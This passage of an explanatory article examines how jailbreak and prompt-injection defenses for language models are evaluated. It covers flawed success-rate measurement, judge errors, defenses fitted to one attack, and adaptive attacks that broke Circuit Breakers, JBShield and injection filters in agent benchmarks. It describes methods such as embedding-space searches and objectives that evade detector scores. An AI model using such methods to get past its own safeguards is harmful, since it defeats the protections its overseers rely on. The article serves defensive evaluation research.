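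To separate the two effects, Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 responses at every setting. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose with temperature. More random sampling gave many requests a small chance of success where they had almost none before. This barely changes the average success rate, but it makes at least one success in 49 tries much more likely.

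Chouldechova and colleagues then applied this to an earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods. For one Llama 2 model, that study had tried each plain request once, with a 31% success rate, but had given the jailbreaks about 50 tries. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each plain request 50 times at a high temperature, 83% succeeded. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 88%, and most had scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but the plain requests probably beat most of the jailbreaks. A defense paper would make the same mistake if it counted an attack as successful when any of ten attempts worked without the defense, but allowed only one attempt with it.

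An attack success rate can be invalid because some of the test requests are not harmful. The same 17-method study used 160 supposedly harmful requests, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Answering that request would not violate a company's usage policy under any reasonable reading. The study also reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for requests about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one of the ten requests in that category clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. When a model answers an acceptable request, the measured success rate rises even though the model's defenses have not failed.

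### Errors by the judge

The other common threat to validity is the judge. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected the criteria that well-known jailbreak papers had used. GCG counted a response as a success if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases. GPTFuzzer trained a classifier to detect whether the response answered the prompt. CodeAttack had a language model rate violations of OpenAI's policy from 1 to 5. A response that agrees to help and then provides nothing useful would be a success by GCG's criterion and probably a failure by CodeAttack's.

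Even with agreed criteria, judges make mistakes, and these affect the success rate in a predictable way. With one attempt per behavior, the expected rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of truly harmful responses that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly marks as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have a true rate of 50%, and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if, for instance, the judge catches 76% of harmful responses from the first system and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones, while the figures for the second system are 90% and 30%. A reader would conclude that the first system is safer, although only the judge's mistakes differ.

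False positives also undermine the lower-bound argument, because they can push the measured success rate above the true vulnerability. The problem grows with the number of attempts, since one mistaken verdict is enough to count a behavior as broken. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, an attack that never works will appear to succeed on about 63% of behaviors after 100 attempts each.

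In September 2026, Mu compared the accuracy of six of the judges in use on two sets of responses with human labels. The first set has 400 responses, including refusals, from four models. The second, which Huang and colleagues built to be difficult, has 330 responses from GPT-4o mini. They sent the model 60 harmful questions in 11 jailbreak versions each and discarded the responses with refusal phrases. They labeled a response as a success only if it gave a complete, clear and relevant answer, and 73 of the 330 qualified.

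JADES was the most accurate judge on both sets. It splits the harmful request into smaller questions and scores the response on each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second, and wrongly marked 5.8% and 3.9% of the failures as successes. StrongREJECT, which first checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the answer is, came second with 89.5% and 93.0% agreement. JailbreakBench's judge agreed with the human labels on 85.5% of the second set, but only 64.7% of the responses it marked as successes were real ones.

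Those figures imply that JailbreakBench's judge marked about 85 of the 330 responses as successes, 55 of them correctly, and missed another 18 successes. It would report an overall success rate of 26%, close to the true 22%, because the false positives and missed successes partly cancel. They cancel much less when a behavior counts as broken after any success in many attempts, since a single false positive is enough to count a behavior as broken, while a missed success often doesn't change the count because the judge detects another success on the same behavior.

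Mu gave five of the six methods the same language model, which makes the methods comparable but means that some judges differ from the versions their designers released. Huang and colleagues had reported 97.27% accuracy for their own judge on the second set, but it fell behind JADES on that set in Mu's test. JADES's developers built the first set and the developers of another judge in the comparison built the second, so JADES's lead on the second set is the more persuasive result.

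Attacks can make judging much harder. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) ran five attacks, including plain requests, on four open models and compared the verdicts of four judges with 6,642 human labels. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, many of the judges did little better than guessing. For example, HarmBench's judge correctly classified 45% of the plain-request responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Having several judges vote didn't solve the problem, because on some behaviors almost all the judges agreed on the wrong verdict.

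Much of the apparent conflict between these results and Mu's probably comes from how the responses were chosen. To save labor, Schwinn and colleagues first ran a version of StrongREJECT on every response and asked people to label only those it had marked as harmful. That removed most of the ordinary refusals, which any judge gets right, and kept the harmless responses that one judge had already misclassified. The near-chance accuracy therefore applies to hard cases, which still matter because they determine whether a behavior counts as broken.

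How much judges disagree also depends on the target. Beyer and colleagues ran HarmBench's judge and StrongREJECT on about 5.3 million responses and found that the gap between their success rates varied by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% between models. Changing the judge can therefore change which of two models looks safer, though this result doesn't show which judge was right. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case where the cause was visible. Two judges often misclassified Claude 2.1's distinctive safe answers as compliance, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

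### Attackers that exploit the judge

An attack can benefit from a judge's errors even if nobody designed it to. Best-of-N keeps sampling until the judge reports a success, so it eventually finds responses that the judge wrongly counts as successes. Schwinn and colleagues let Best-of-N make up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one of their comparisons, it had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after they multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision on that attack, which is the share of reported successes that people confirmed.

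That correction is rough because it assumes each behavior has only one positive verdict. If 30% of positives are real and their errors are independent, the chance that the attacker truly succeeded on a behavior is 30% with one positive and 83% with five. Schwinn and colleagues found that results became more reliable when they collected several positives per behavior instead of stopping at the first.

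Other attacks use the judge's score directly in their search. GCG-REINFORCE, a variant of GCG, looks for suffixes whose responses a judge scores highly, which rewards mistakes by the judge as much as real harm. Schwinn and colleagues followed several attacks as their searches progressed and found no clear increase in how harmful people rated the responses. But people rated only responses that the judge already considered harmful, so later stages may still have produced more such responses, even if each was no more harmful than before.

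*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) gives the most extreme measured example of an inflated success rate. It includes a human check of attacks on a Llama 3 model with Circuit Breakers, a defense that trains a model to produce incoherent text when a request would lead it toward harmful content. For one attack, the StrongREJECT judge gave a success rate of 36.7% (22 of 60 behaviors). One of the researchers, who didn't know which attack or defense had produced each response, then labeled all 65 responses that the judge had marked as harmful. By those labels the success rate was 11.7% (7 of 60), so the judge had overstated it by 213%.

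The 213% figure comes from one attack, one defense and one person's labels, so it shouldn't be used as a general correction. The error may be unusually large for Circuit Breakers, because judges have trouble with incoherent text. The same study found that Llama Guard 3 and 4 gave high harmfulness scores to gibberish from the defended model, and that another judge, AEGIS, counted empty responses as successes. A defense that works by garbling the output can therefore look weaker than it is. Like Schwinn and colleagues, the researchers checked only the responses that the judge had counted as successes, so their correction couldn't add any that it had missed and could only lower the success rate.

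The study also trained an attacker to produce prompts that StrongREJECT would score highly, then compared it with its untrained version on 40 new behaviors. Against the model with Circuit Breakers, training raised the success rate from 25% to 72% according to StrongREJECT, but only from 50% to 60% according to HarmBench's judge, which was not used in training. Some of the larger gain may therefore come from the attacker learning to satisfy StrongREJECT in particular, although the two judges also define success differently. Against two models with other defensive training, the gains were similar under both judges, at 22 and 30 percentage points with StrongREJECT and 20 and 25 with HarmBench's judge.

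## How defenses come to fit the attack they are tested on

A defense can become fitted to one particular attack, much as an attacker can learn to satisfy one particular judge. This can happen without anyone cheating, because designers usually run a standard attack while they work and keep the changes that lower its success rate. Some of those changes fix the weakness that the attack exploits. Others lower the measured success rate only by interfering with the attack algorithm, such as by catching a trace that it leaves in its prompts, scrambling prompts that depend on exact characters, training the model on that attack's output, or denying its search useful feedback.

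### Catching gibberish

GCG's gibberish suffixes have high perplexity, so a filter can catch them by blocking any prompt whose perplexity is above some threshold. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. Without the filter, GCG succeeded on 79% of behaviors against Vicuna and 96% against Guanaco, both open models. The filter caught GCG's prompts on both. A second version scored each prompt in windows of ten tokens, so that surrounding fluent text couldn't mask a short stretch of gibberish. This version caught every GCG prompt on all five models tested.

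With that threshold, the filter lets every plain AdvBench request through, because it detects odd text and a harmful request needn't contain any. Harmless requests sometimes contain odd text, and the windowed version blocked about 9% of ordinary instructions. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that code, web addresses and mathematics can have high perplexity too.

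Jain and colleagues also tried a defense-aware attack, which added perplexity to GCG's loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ppl}}$$

With α at 0.1, the prompts almost always passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. With larger weights, the attack did worse than sending the harmful request with no suffix at all. Jain and colleagues concluded only that existing text optimizers couldn't satisfy both goals at once. Just shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 raised the attack's success rate from 32% to 52% and the share of prompts that passed the windowed filter from 17% to 32%.

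*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) describes suffixes that were optimized against a perplexity filter on three models and had lower perplexity than natural prompts. The attacker only had to make a model write the word "purple", which is much easier than extracting a detailed harmful answer, but the result still shows that a suffix can work without having high perplexity.

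An attacker who writes fluent text from the start avoids the problem, which is why the filter in JailbreakBench made no difference to PAIR. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) repeated the comparison in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, using a windowed filter set to block 1% of ordinary instructions. The filter blocked all 100 prompts with a precomputed suffix and none of the 100 from a fluent search modeled on AutoDAN. On Vicuna, it reduced the suffix's success rate from 32% to 0% and the fluent search's from 74% to 72%.

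Filters still catch some fluent attacks. In *LatentBreak* (2025), a filter based on the most improbable ten-token window in a prompt cut AutoDAN's success rate to nearly zero. Alotaibi and Ahmed's search only recombined 30 fluent sentences, so its prompts probably had fewer improbable passages. Whether a fluent attack passes therefore depends on the filter's threshold, its window and the prompts.

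A filter that reads the model's answers is less sensitive to how the attacker wrote the prompt than one that reads the prompt itself. In *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025), Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, blocked 52% to 56% of answers, whichever of three methods produced the suffix. A perplexity filter in the same study stopped GCG's suffixes but missed others that looked more like ordinary instructions.

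### Scrambling fragile prompts

GCG's suffixes are also brittle, and changing a few characters usually stops them from working. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) builds a defense on this. It makes several copies of the incoming prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and has the model answer every copy. It then takes a majority vote on whether the answers are jailbreaks and returns an answer from the majority. Without the defense, GCG succeeded on 98% of behaviors against Vicuna and 51% against Llama 2. With more than six copies and randomly swapped characters, SmoothLLM brought both rates below 1%.

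The vote amplifies whichever outcome is more common. If each altered copy of a jailbreak independently fails with probability β, the chance that at least half of *N* copies fail is

$$P = \sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\, \beta^{t} (1-\beta)^{N-t}$$

With seven copies, a brittle prompt with β = 0.8 fails 97% of the time, while a sturdier prompt with β = 0.2 fails only 3% of the time. Against the sturdier prompt, voting makes the defense worse than a single altered copy would be. The mathematical guarantee that Robey and colleagues derived for SmoothLLM assumes that a suffix stops working once a certain number of its characters have changed, so it covers only jailbreaks that use brittle suffixes.

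PAIR's prompts depend on their meaning, which a few typos usually don't change. SmoothLLM cut PAIR's success rate by only about half on Vicuna and GPT-4, but by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5.

Robey and colleagues tried to attack their own defense, SmoothLLM. GCG can't compute a gradient through SmoothLLM's random character changes, so they optimized suffixes against a stand-in that altered tokens instead, then tested those suffixes on SmoothLLM. They did no better than suffixes computed for an undefended model. But the search never ran on SmoothLLM directly, so its failure is only weak evidence that more robust suffixes don't exist.

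Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a version of SmoothLLM with four copies and 10% of the characters swapped. On Vicuna, it reduced the precomputed suffix's success rate from 32% to 5%. It reduced the fluent search's success rate only from 74% to 65%. That search scored each candidate by its average result over altered copies.

On Llama 2, the fluent search succeeded more often with the defense (50% of behaviors) than without it (15%). To find out why, Alotaibi and Ahmed sent the prompts from one defended run to the undefended model, where they worked on 42% of behaviors, compared with 53% with the defense. Most of the increase had therefore come from better prompts, and the 15% baseline had underestimated how vulnerable the undefended model was. The defended search had started from the undefended search's results, and looking for prompts that survive alteration may have led it to stronger ones.

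### Training on one attack

Mazeika and colleagues published HarmBench together with R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG. Running GCG in full for every training example would have taken too long, so they kept a pool of 180 attack prompts and ran five GCG steps on a few of them at each model update. The training made the model less likely to produce the opening that GCG optimizes for and more likely to give a standard refusal. They compared R2D2 with Zephyr, an ordinary chat model built on the same base model, on HarmBench's 400 text behaviors.

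| Attack | Success on Zephyr | Success on R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| AutoDAN | 75.0% | 17.0% |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% |

A tester who used only GCG would conclude that the training had cut the model's vulnerability by more than 90%. But the highest success rate of any attack in the comparison fell only from 75% to 61%. On the 200 behaviors that are simple, self-contained requests, GCG succeeded on 0% and TAP on 76.5%.

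R2D2 also resisted attacks other than GCG. The drop in AutoDAN's success rate is expected, because its search uses the same loss that the training worked against. The handwritten jailbreaks don't use that loss, so the drop in their success rate suggests that the model also learned to refuse more generally. Mazeika and colleagues noted that the gains were smaller against attacks unlike GCG, and suggested training on several different attacks.

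Training made R2D2 much less likely to begin a harmful answer, but it would often continue one that someone else had started. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) later tested this in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* by writing the agreeing first words of R2D2's reply and letting the model continue. It produced harmful content for 46.9% of behaviors.

### Stalling the search

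When Mazeika and colleagues ran GCG on R2D2, the attack's loss stayed high no matter how many steps it ran. TAP still found jailbreaks for most behaviors, so the loss curve alone could mislead a reader into thinking there were none.

Image recognition researchers already knew this problem, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner named "obfuscated gradients" in 2018. Suppose a defense rounds every pixel value before classification. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and gives the attacker no direction to search in, even though images that fool the classifier still exist. According to Jain and colleagues, white-box attackers can overcome such defenses by changing the optimization procedure, though this may take considerable extra computation.

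A search on a language model can also fail when the gradient is good, because the loss is only a proxy for a successful jailbreak. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (Kumar, Liao and colleagues, 2024) draws on earlier work which found that a low loss is neither necessary nor sufficient for a jailbreak. Many of the suffixes that GCG discards during its search would have worked.

### The Circuit Breakers case

Circuit Breakers was an attempt to get away from defending against one attack at a time. Zou, Phan and one of their co-authors had also worked on HarmBench and R2D2. This time they trained on harmful answers instead of attack prompts. While a model processes text, it represents that text internally as long lists of numbers. For harmful text, the training pushes these representations away from those of the original model by minimizing

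$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}} = \max\left(0,\; \cos(r_{\text{original}},\, r_{\text{new}})\right)$$

The cosine is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. A second loss keeps the representations of harmless text close to the originals. If this works, any harmful answer the model starts should turn into nonsense or a refusal, however the attacker wrote the prompt.

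Zou, Phan and colleagues called the method "attack-agnostic" and tested it more broadly than most. Across nine attacks and plain requests, the average success rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on a Mistral model and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3. But they had used static attack prompts to choose the training settings, so the defense wasn't wholly independent of known attacks.

The toughest test that Zou, Phan and colleagues ran on Circuit Breakers was an embedding-space attack. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. An attacker who has the weights can skip the tokens and feed in any numbers, including ones that match no token, so the search is continuous, like a search over pixels. Without Circuit Breakers, this attack succeeded on 92.1% of behaviors against the Mistral model and 80.4% against Llama 3. Circuit Breakers reduced those rates to 15.7% and 9.6%. The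 researchers presented such attacks as proxies for a worst-case attacker.

Text suffixes also had little success. Kumar and colleagues trained a language model, AmpleGCG-Plus, to write GCG-like suffixes in bulk. With 200 suffixes per request, it succeeded on 95 of 100 requests to the ordinary Llama 2 and on none of them once Llama 2 had Circuit Breakers. They then tried all 520 AdvBench requests against the defended model and succeeded on ten, with 65 different suffixes. They had trained the generator on suffixes that worked against the ordinary model, so this was a transfer attack with no search against the defense. The ten successes proved that such jailbreaks existed but gave little indication of how many a search against the defended model would find.

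In July 2024, Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, repeated the embedding-space attack with three changes:

- **Optimizer:** The original optimizer was very sensitive to its learning rate, which sets the size of each step. They replaced it with one that uses only the sign of the gradient.
- **Initialization:** The original search started from a row of "x" characters. The model would produce the desired opening and then continue with more x's. They started from an ordinary sentence instead.
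- **Number of generations:** They collected a response after every five steps, 20 in total for each request, and counted a success if any of them was harmful.

The first two changes raised the success rate to 57.2% on the Mistral model and 51.7% on Llama 3. Adding the third raised it to 100% on both. Schwinn and Geisler hadn't tuned any of the settings.

The 57.2% and 51.7% figures compare more fairly with the original results, because the third change also made success easier by allowing 20 chances per request. Even by those figures, the attack had become three to six times as successful through changes that required no extra computation. The 100% figure doesn't show how Circuit Breakers compares with other models, because the new attack also reached 100% on Llama 2, Vicuna and another Mistral model without the defense. Errors by the judge probably don't explain the increase. Schwinn and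 Geisler read 20 of the responses it had marked as harmful and found one mistake, on a request where other responses were harmful.

Schwinn and Geisler didn't test whether Circuit Breakers had obfuscated its gradients, so we can't conclude that it did. They found faults in the attack. Its optimizer made poor progress, and when it did reach its target, that target was an opening followed by a row of x's.

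### The case for the defenders

Customers reach a hosted model through a company's servers, which accept text but not embeddings. Zou, Phan and colleagues had called embedding access an unrealistically strong assumption before anyone re-tested their work, and Schwinn and Geisler agreed that it matters mostly for open models. Jain and colleagues argue that even there, an attacker who has the weights can simply fine-tune the refusals away. The re-test doesn't measure how often customers could jailbreak a hosted model with Circuit Breakers, but it removes the best evidence that the defense would hold up against a worst-case attacker. Human attackers have since broken the defense with ordinary text, as have programs trained by reinforcement learning.

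Defenders also argue that stopping easy, well-known attacks is useful even if better ones exist. A published suffix is easy to copy, and a filter that blocks it will stop people who don't know how to make their own. A static attack set measures that benefit quite well. Jain and colleagues add that a perplexity filter could help a company identify malicious users, or send suspicious prompts to further checks instead of refusing them.

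They also argue that a defense is valuable if it greatly increases the computation an attacker needs. Robey and colleagues make a similar point by comparing GCG, which needs about 256,000 model evaluations to produce one suffix, with SmoothLLM, which typically needs at most 20 to answer a prompt. But an attacker can switch methods, so making one algorithm need more computation hinders the attacker only if the alternatives also need a lot. Alotaibi and Ahmed used two searches to attack Vicuna behind a separate safety classifier. The fluent genetic search evaluated a median of 720 candidates per behavior and succeeded on 3% of behaviors. An attacker model that rewrote its own prompts, much as PAIR does, evaluated a median of 24 and succeeded on 19%.

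### Telling a strong defense from a stalled search

Ordinary results can show some signs of a stalled search. An attacker with the weights can run any black-box attack, so the best white-box attack should do at least as well as the best black-box one. On R2D2, GCG succeeded on 5.5% of behaviors with full access to the model, while TAP succeeded on 60.8% with access only to text. The white-box search must have missed existing jailbreaks.

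An attack with no realistic limits is another useful check. Schwinn and Geisler expected an unconstrained embedding attack to succeed every time, as similar attacks do in other fields, so they suspected a flaw in the attack when its original success rate was 9.6%. Reaching 100% shows that the optimizer works, but not that text jailbreaks are common, so a tester still has to search for those separately.

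Recording the loss and the model's answers separately also helps. If the loss stays high, the tester should try another optimizer or starting point before crediting the defense. If the loss falls but the answers remain harmless, the search is probably optimizing the wrong objective, as it was when the model answered with x's. A tester can check the objective directly by computing the loss of a jailbreak that another attack found. If that loss is no lower than the loss of failed prompts, the search would have discarded a working jailbreak.

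Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a detector that reads a model's internal representations. It blocked none of the prompts from the fluent search on Vicuna and 48 of 100 on Llama 2. But without the detector, the same search had broken only one of those 48 behaviors on Llama 2. The search's objective, the log-probability of an agreeing opening, had a median of −0.001 on Vicuna, close to the maximum of 0, but −1.339 on Llama 2. They therefore gave the detector no credit for the 48 and recorded them as behaviors for which the search had found no way past it within its budget.

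## Attacks designed against a known defense

A tester can try a different published attack to expose a defense that works only against one attack. A more direct approach is to study the defense and build an attack for it.

### Thirteen defenses that had already passed adaptive tests

The method comes from image recognition. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting manipulated images, and how Athalye and colleagues broke seven of nine defenses accepted at a 2018 conference, all of which relied on obfuscated gradients. Researchers responded by attacking their own defenses before publishing them. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly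 all by 2020.

Tramèr and colleagues then checked whether these better-tested defenses were any stronger. They chose 13 defenses based on a variety of ideas from three leading machine-learning conferences, and broke all of them at least partly without needing new techniques. Most of the defenses added no robustness. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of every defense, and all who replied agreed that the attacks worked. Almost all of the designers had run adaptive attacks of their own, but these were often built against an earlier defense and reused without changes.

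### How to build an attack for one defense

The first step is to study the defense. Tramèr and colleagues read each defense's paper and source code and wrote down reasons it might still fail.

The next step is to find the one or two components that a complicated defense often depends on, because an attack on those is simpler and stronger than an attack on everything. One of the 13 defenses, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to an image then make the output jump, so attackers have no usable gradient, and the defense depends on that. When a loss is hard to differentiate, Tramèr and colleagues recommend trying search methods that need only the model's outputs.

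The attacker then chooses an objective that targets this component. A good objective is consistent, meaning that a better score always indicates a stronger attack. Tramèr and colleagues found that many designers had used objectives that would have failed even with a perfect optimizer. The first embedding-space attack on Circuit Breakers had a similar fault, since the model could produce the target opening and then output a row of x's. To get past a detector, an attacker can pick an ordinary image of a different class and search for a small change to the input that makes its internal representation in the model match that image's.

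Tramèr and colleagues then tuned their attacks. They started with the simplest attack that might work and added complexity only when it failed, because failures of simple attacks are easier to diagnose. They used what they learned from each failure to revise the objective or the optimizer. Their final attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the defenses' designers had tried.

With language models, researchers also need to check successful attacks by hand, as Nasr and colleagues did with all of theirs. In one of their tests, the attacker had to make the model print a set phrase. The attack program scored highly by repeating the phrase many times, which made the model likely to echo it but revealed little about the defense.

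Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" because no single strategy would have broken all 13 defenses they studied. Five years later, two of those researchers helped break 12 language-model defenses largely with automated searches, though people still had to decide what feedback each search received.

### Twelve defenses for language models

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues adapted the scoring and feedback of existing search methods to each defense. They mainly used two programs.

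The first attack uses reinforcement learning. An attacker model is given the methods section of the paper describing the defense. It writes a prompt, receives the target's reply and a score designed for that defense, and tries again, for five rounds per session and 32 sessions per test case. Training then makes the attacker model more likely to write the kind of text that scored well.

The second is an evolutionary search that keeps a varied pool of earlier attempts. A language model writes improved versions, and another model rates the results from 1 to 10. The search could query the target up to 800 times per scenario. When the defense was a filter, the search also received the filter's verdict and confidence score, so it could make progress even while the filter blocked every attempt.

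Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning on four defenses:

- **RPO** adds protective text to the model's prompt, which its designers optimized against known jailbreaks. The attack succeeded on 98% of behaviors from HarmBench. GCG, run much as its inventors had described it, succeeded on 96%.
- **Circuit Breakers** fell on 100% of HarmBench behaviors, this time to ordinary text instead of embeddings.
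- **StruQ** trains a model to ignore instructions in the data it reads. The attacker had to make the model print a set phrase, and succeeded in every case tested.
- **Data Sentinel** is the detector that must repeat a hidden key. Its designers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, including GCG. The new attacker had to get past the detector and also make the model do a different task, such as spotting spam instead of judging sentiment. The model did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense.

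Nasr and colleagues tested the other eight with the evolutionary search on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent uses tools such as email and a calendar. The attacker plants text in the data the agent reads and succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task. They compared the search with a static prompt supplied with the benchmark. The last column shows how many of the benchmark's ordinary tasks the agent completed.

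| Target | Kind of defense | Success of static prompt | Success of search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| with Spotlighting | Prompting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| with Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| with Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| with PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| with Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 59% |
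| with PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| with MELON | Secret check | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 35% | 100% | 57% |
| MetaSecAlign, based on Llama 3.3 70B | Training | 5% | 96% | 73% |

Spotlighting marks the trusted text with delimiters, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted data. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks, while Model Armor is a proprietary Google product. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls. MetaSecAlign is a model trained to resist injections, and its designers had reported that AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time. Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest in which human attackers broke every scenario.

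### Reading the results against the undefended baseline

On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search succeeded 99% of the time with Spotlighting and 100% without it, so Spotlighting made almost no difference to this attack. A test with only the static prompt would also have shown little effect, since that prompt succeeded 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% without.

Testing on a different model would have hidden the problem. On MetaSecAlign, the static prompt succeeded 1% of the time with Spotlighting, but only 5% without it. On OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, it never succeeded, even with no defense, so any defense tested there would have looked perfect against the static prompt. The search broke the undefended GPT-5 Mini in 75% of scenarios.

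The search failed on a quarter of the scenarios against GPT-5 Mini with no defense beyond the model's own training, so when it fails against that model behind a filter, the filter may not be the cause. With the various defenses, the search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini ranged from 47% to 81%. The highest rate, with Protect AI, was above the undefended 75%, but the filter probably didn't help the attacker, because a rate near 75% has a margin of error of about 10 points with 80 scenarios.

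PIGuard reduced the search's success rate from 100% to 71% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 100% to 61% on Llama 3.3, from 96% to 64% on MetaSecAlign and from 75% to 49% on GPT-5 Mini. These drops of 26 to 39 percentage points are too large and consistent to be chance. But Gemini completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, down from 74%, so the filter also obstructed a lot of legitimate work. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would resist attacks as well if someone tuned it to raise an acceptable number of false alarms.

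RPO, StruQ and Circuit Breakers have no undefended baseline under the same attack. The 100% attack success rate against Circuit Breakers shows that the defense doesn't reliably stop text jailbreaks. Without a baseline, we can't tell whether it made them harder to find, because the attack might have needed far fewer attempts on the original model.

### What twelve broken defenses show

Nasr and colleagues warn against using their numbers to rank the defenses. They followed each defense's original evaluation where they could, so the attacker's task ranged from printing a phrase to extracting harmful instructions. They also chose the attack they thought most likely to work for each defense. StruQ's 100% and PIGuard's 71% come from different attacks with different goals.

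Nasr and colleagues gave their attacks ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defense could be broken at all. In their view, a defense that a cluster of GPUs can break in a day is not truly secure. This is a sensible standard for judging a claim that a defense is robust, though the researchers agree that filters have some value against unsophisticated attackers.

Nasr and colleagues broke all 12 defenses they tested, but that doesn't imply that every possible defense would fail. Only RPO and Circuit Breakers were mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, so the direct evidence about jailbreak defenses comes from two cases. The study also left out a class of injection defenses in which the agent fixes its plan before reading any untrusted data. In most of the study's scenarios, injected text could not have changed such a plan, so the design would have blocked the attack. Nasr and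 colleagues point out that these defenses suit only some tasks and make agents less useful.

It is also unclear how much the tailoring contributed. A nearly unmodified GCG broke RPO, and Nasr and colleagues didn't tune the settings of the evolutionary search. For most of the defenses, they didn't compare the attack with an equally long search that lacked the defense-specific feedback. Their results show that there were attacks much stronger than the ones designers had used, but a longer or better general-purpose search might account for part of the improvement.

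### When a defense-aware attack fails

*JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on its own defense, which is the kind of test critics ask for. The defense includes a detector that reads a model's internal representations and computes two scores. The "toxic" score measures how much the prompt resembles harmful requests, and the "jailbreak" score measures how much it resembles known jailbreaks. The detector flags a prompt only if both scores exceed their thresholds. A second component adjusts the representations to steer the model toward a safe answer.

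On Llama 3 8B, JBShield reduced GCG's success rate from 64% to 0%. Zhang and colleagues then modified GCG, AutoDAN and a fuzzing attack to lower the toxic score and raise the jailbreak score, and tested them with 50 prompts per model. All three attacks succeeded on none of the 50 prompts on Llama 3 8B, though the true success rate could still be as high as about 6% with a sample that small. The highest rate on any of five models was 18%. The results don't include the modified attacks' success rates on undefended models, so they don't show whether those attacks could still jailbreak a model without JBShield.

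In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (May 2026) attacked the same defense on Llama 3 8B, with full access to the model and the detector. Zhang and colleagues hadn't described their modified objective in detail, so Derya and Sunar developed their own. They replaced GCG's usual goal, which is to make the model begin its response by agreeing, with three alternatives that they tried on 100 HarmBench prompts.

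The first objective only suppressed the model's internal refusal signal. It produced suffixes for 98 prompts, but JBShield caught nearly all of them, and only six succeeded. The second objective directly targeted JBShield's toxic and jailbreak scores. Lowering the jailbreak score alone was easy but never produced a harmful answer. Lowering the toxic score alone worked for 50% of the suffixes produced. Lowering both worked for 14%, because changes that reduced one score tended to raise the other. JBShield flags a prompt only when both scores are high, so an attacker has to suppress only one.

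The third objective suppressed both refusal and the toxic score. Derya and Sunar report a 53.4% success rate for it, the highest of the three in JBShield's standard configuration. But they divide by the number of suffixes each search produced, which was 88 for this objective and 94 for the toxic-score attack. Both attacks broke 47 of the 100 prompts, so the combined objective was no better by that count.

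The combined attack also succeeded on 27 of the 100 prompts when JBShield's second component was active. Derya and Sunar then recalibrated the detector with different numbers of example prompts and reran the attack each time. It succeeded on between 38 and 59 prompts. The attack needed about 40 GCG steps on average, so the improvement over the original 0% didn't come from heavy computation. JBShield may still offer some protection, since ordinary GCG had succeeded on 64% of Zhang and colleagues' prompts without it, though the two sets of prompts differ.

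Zhang and colleagues' 0% was accurate for the attacks they ran. Like almost all the designers of the 13 earlier defenses, they had tried a defense-aware attack weaker than the best one available. A tailored attack, like a fixed one, can fail because of a poor objective, a poor optimizer or too little time, so its success rate is still only a lower bound on what the best attack could achieve.

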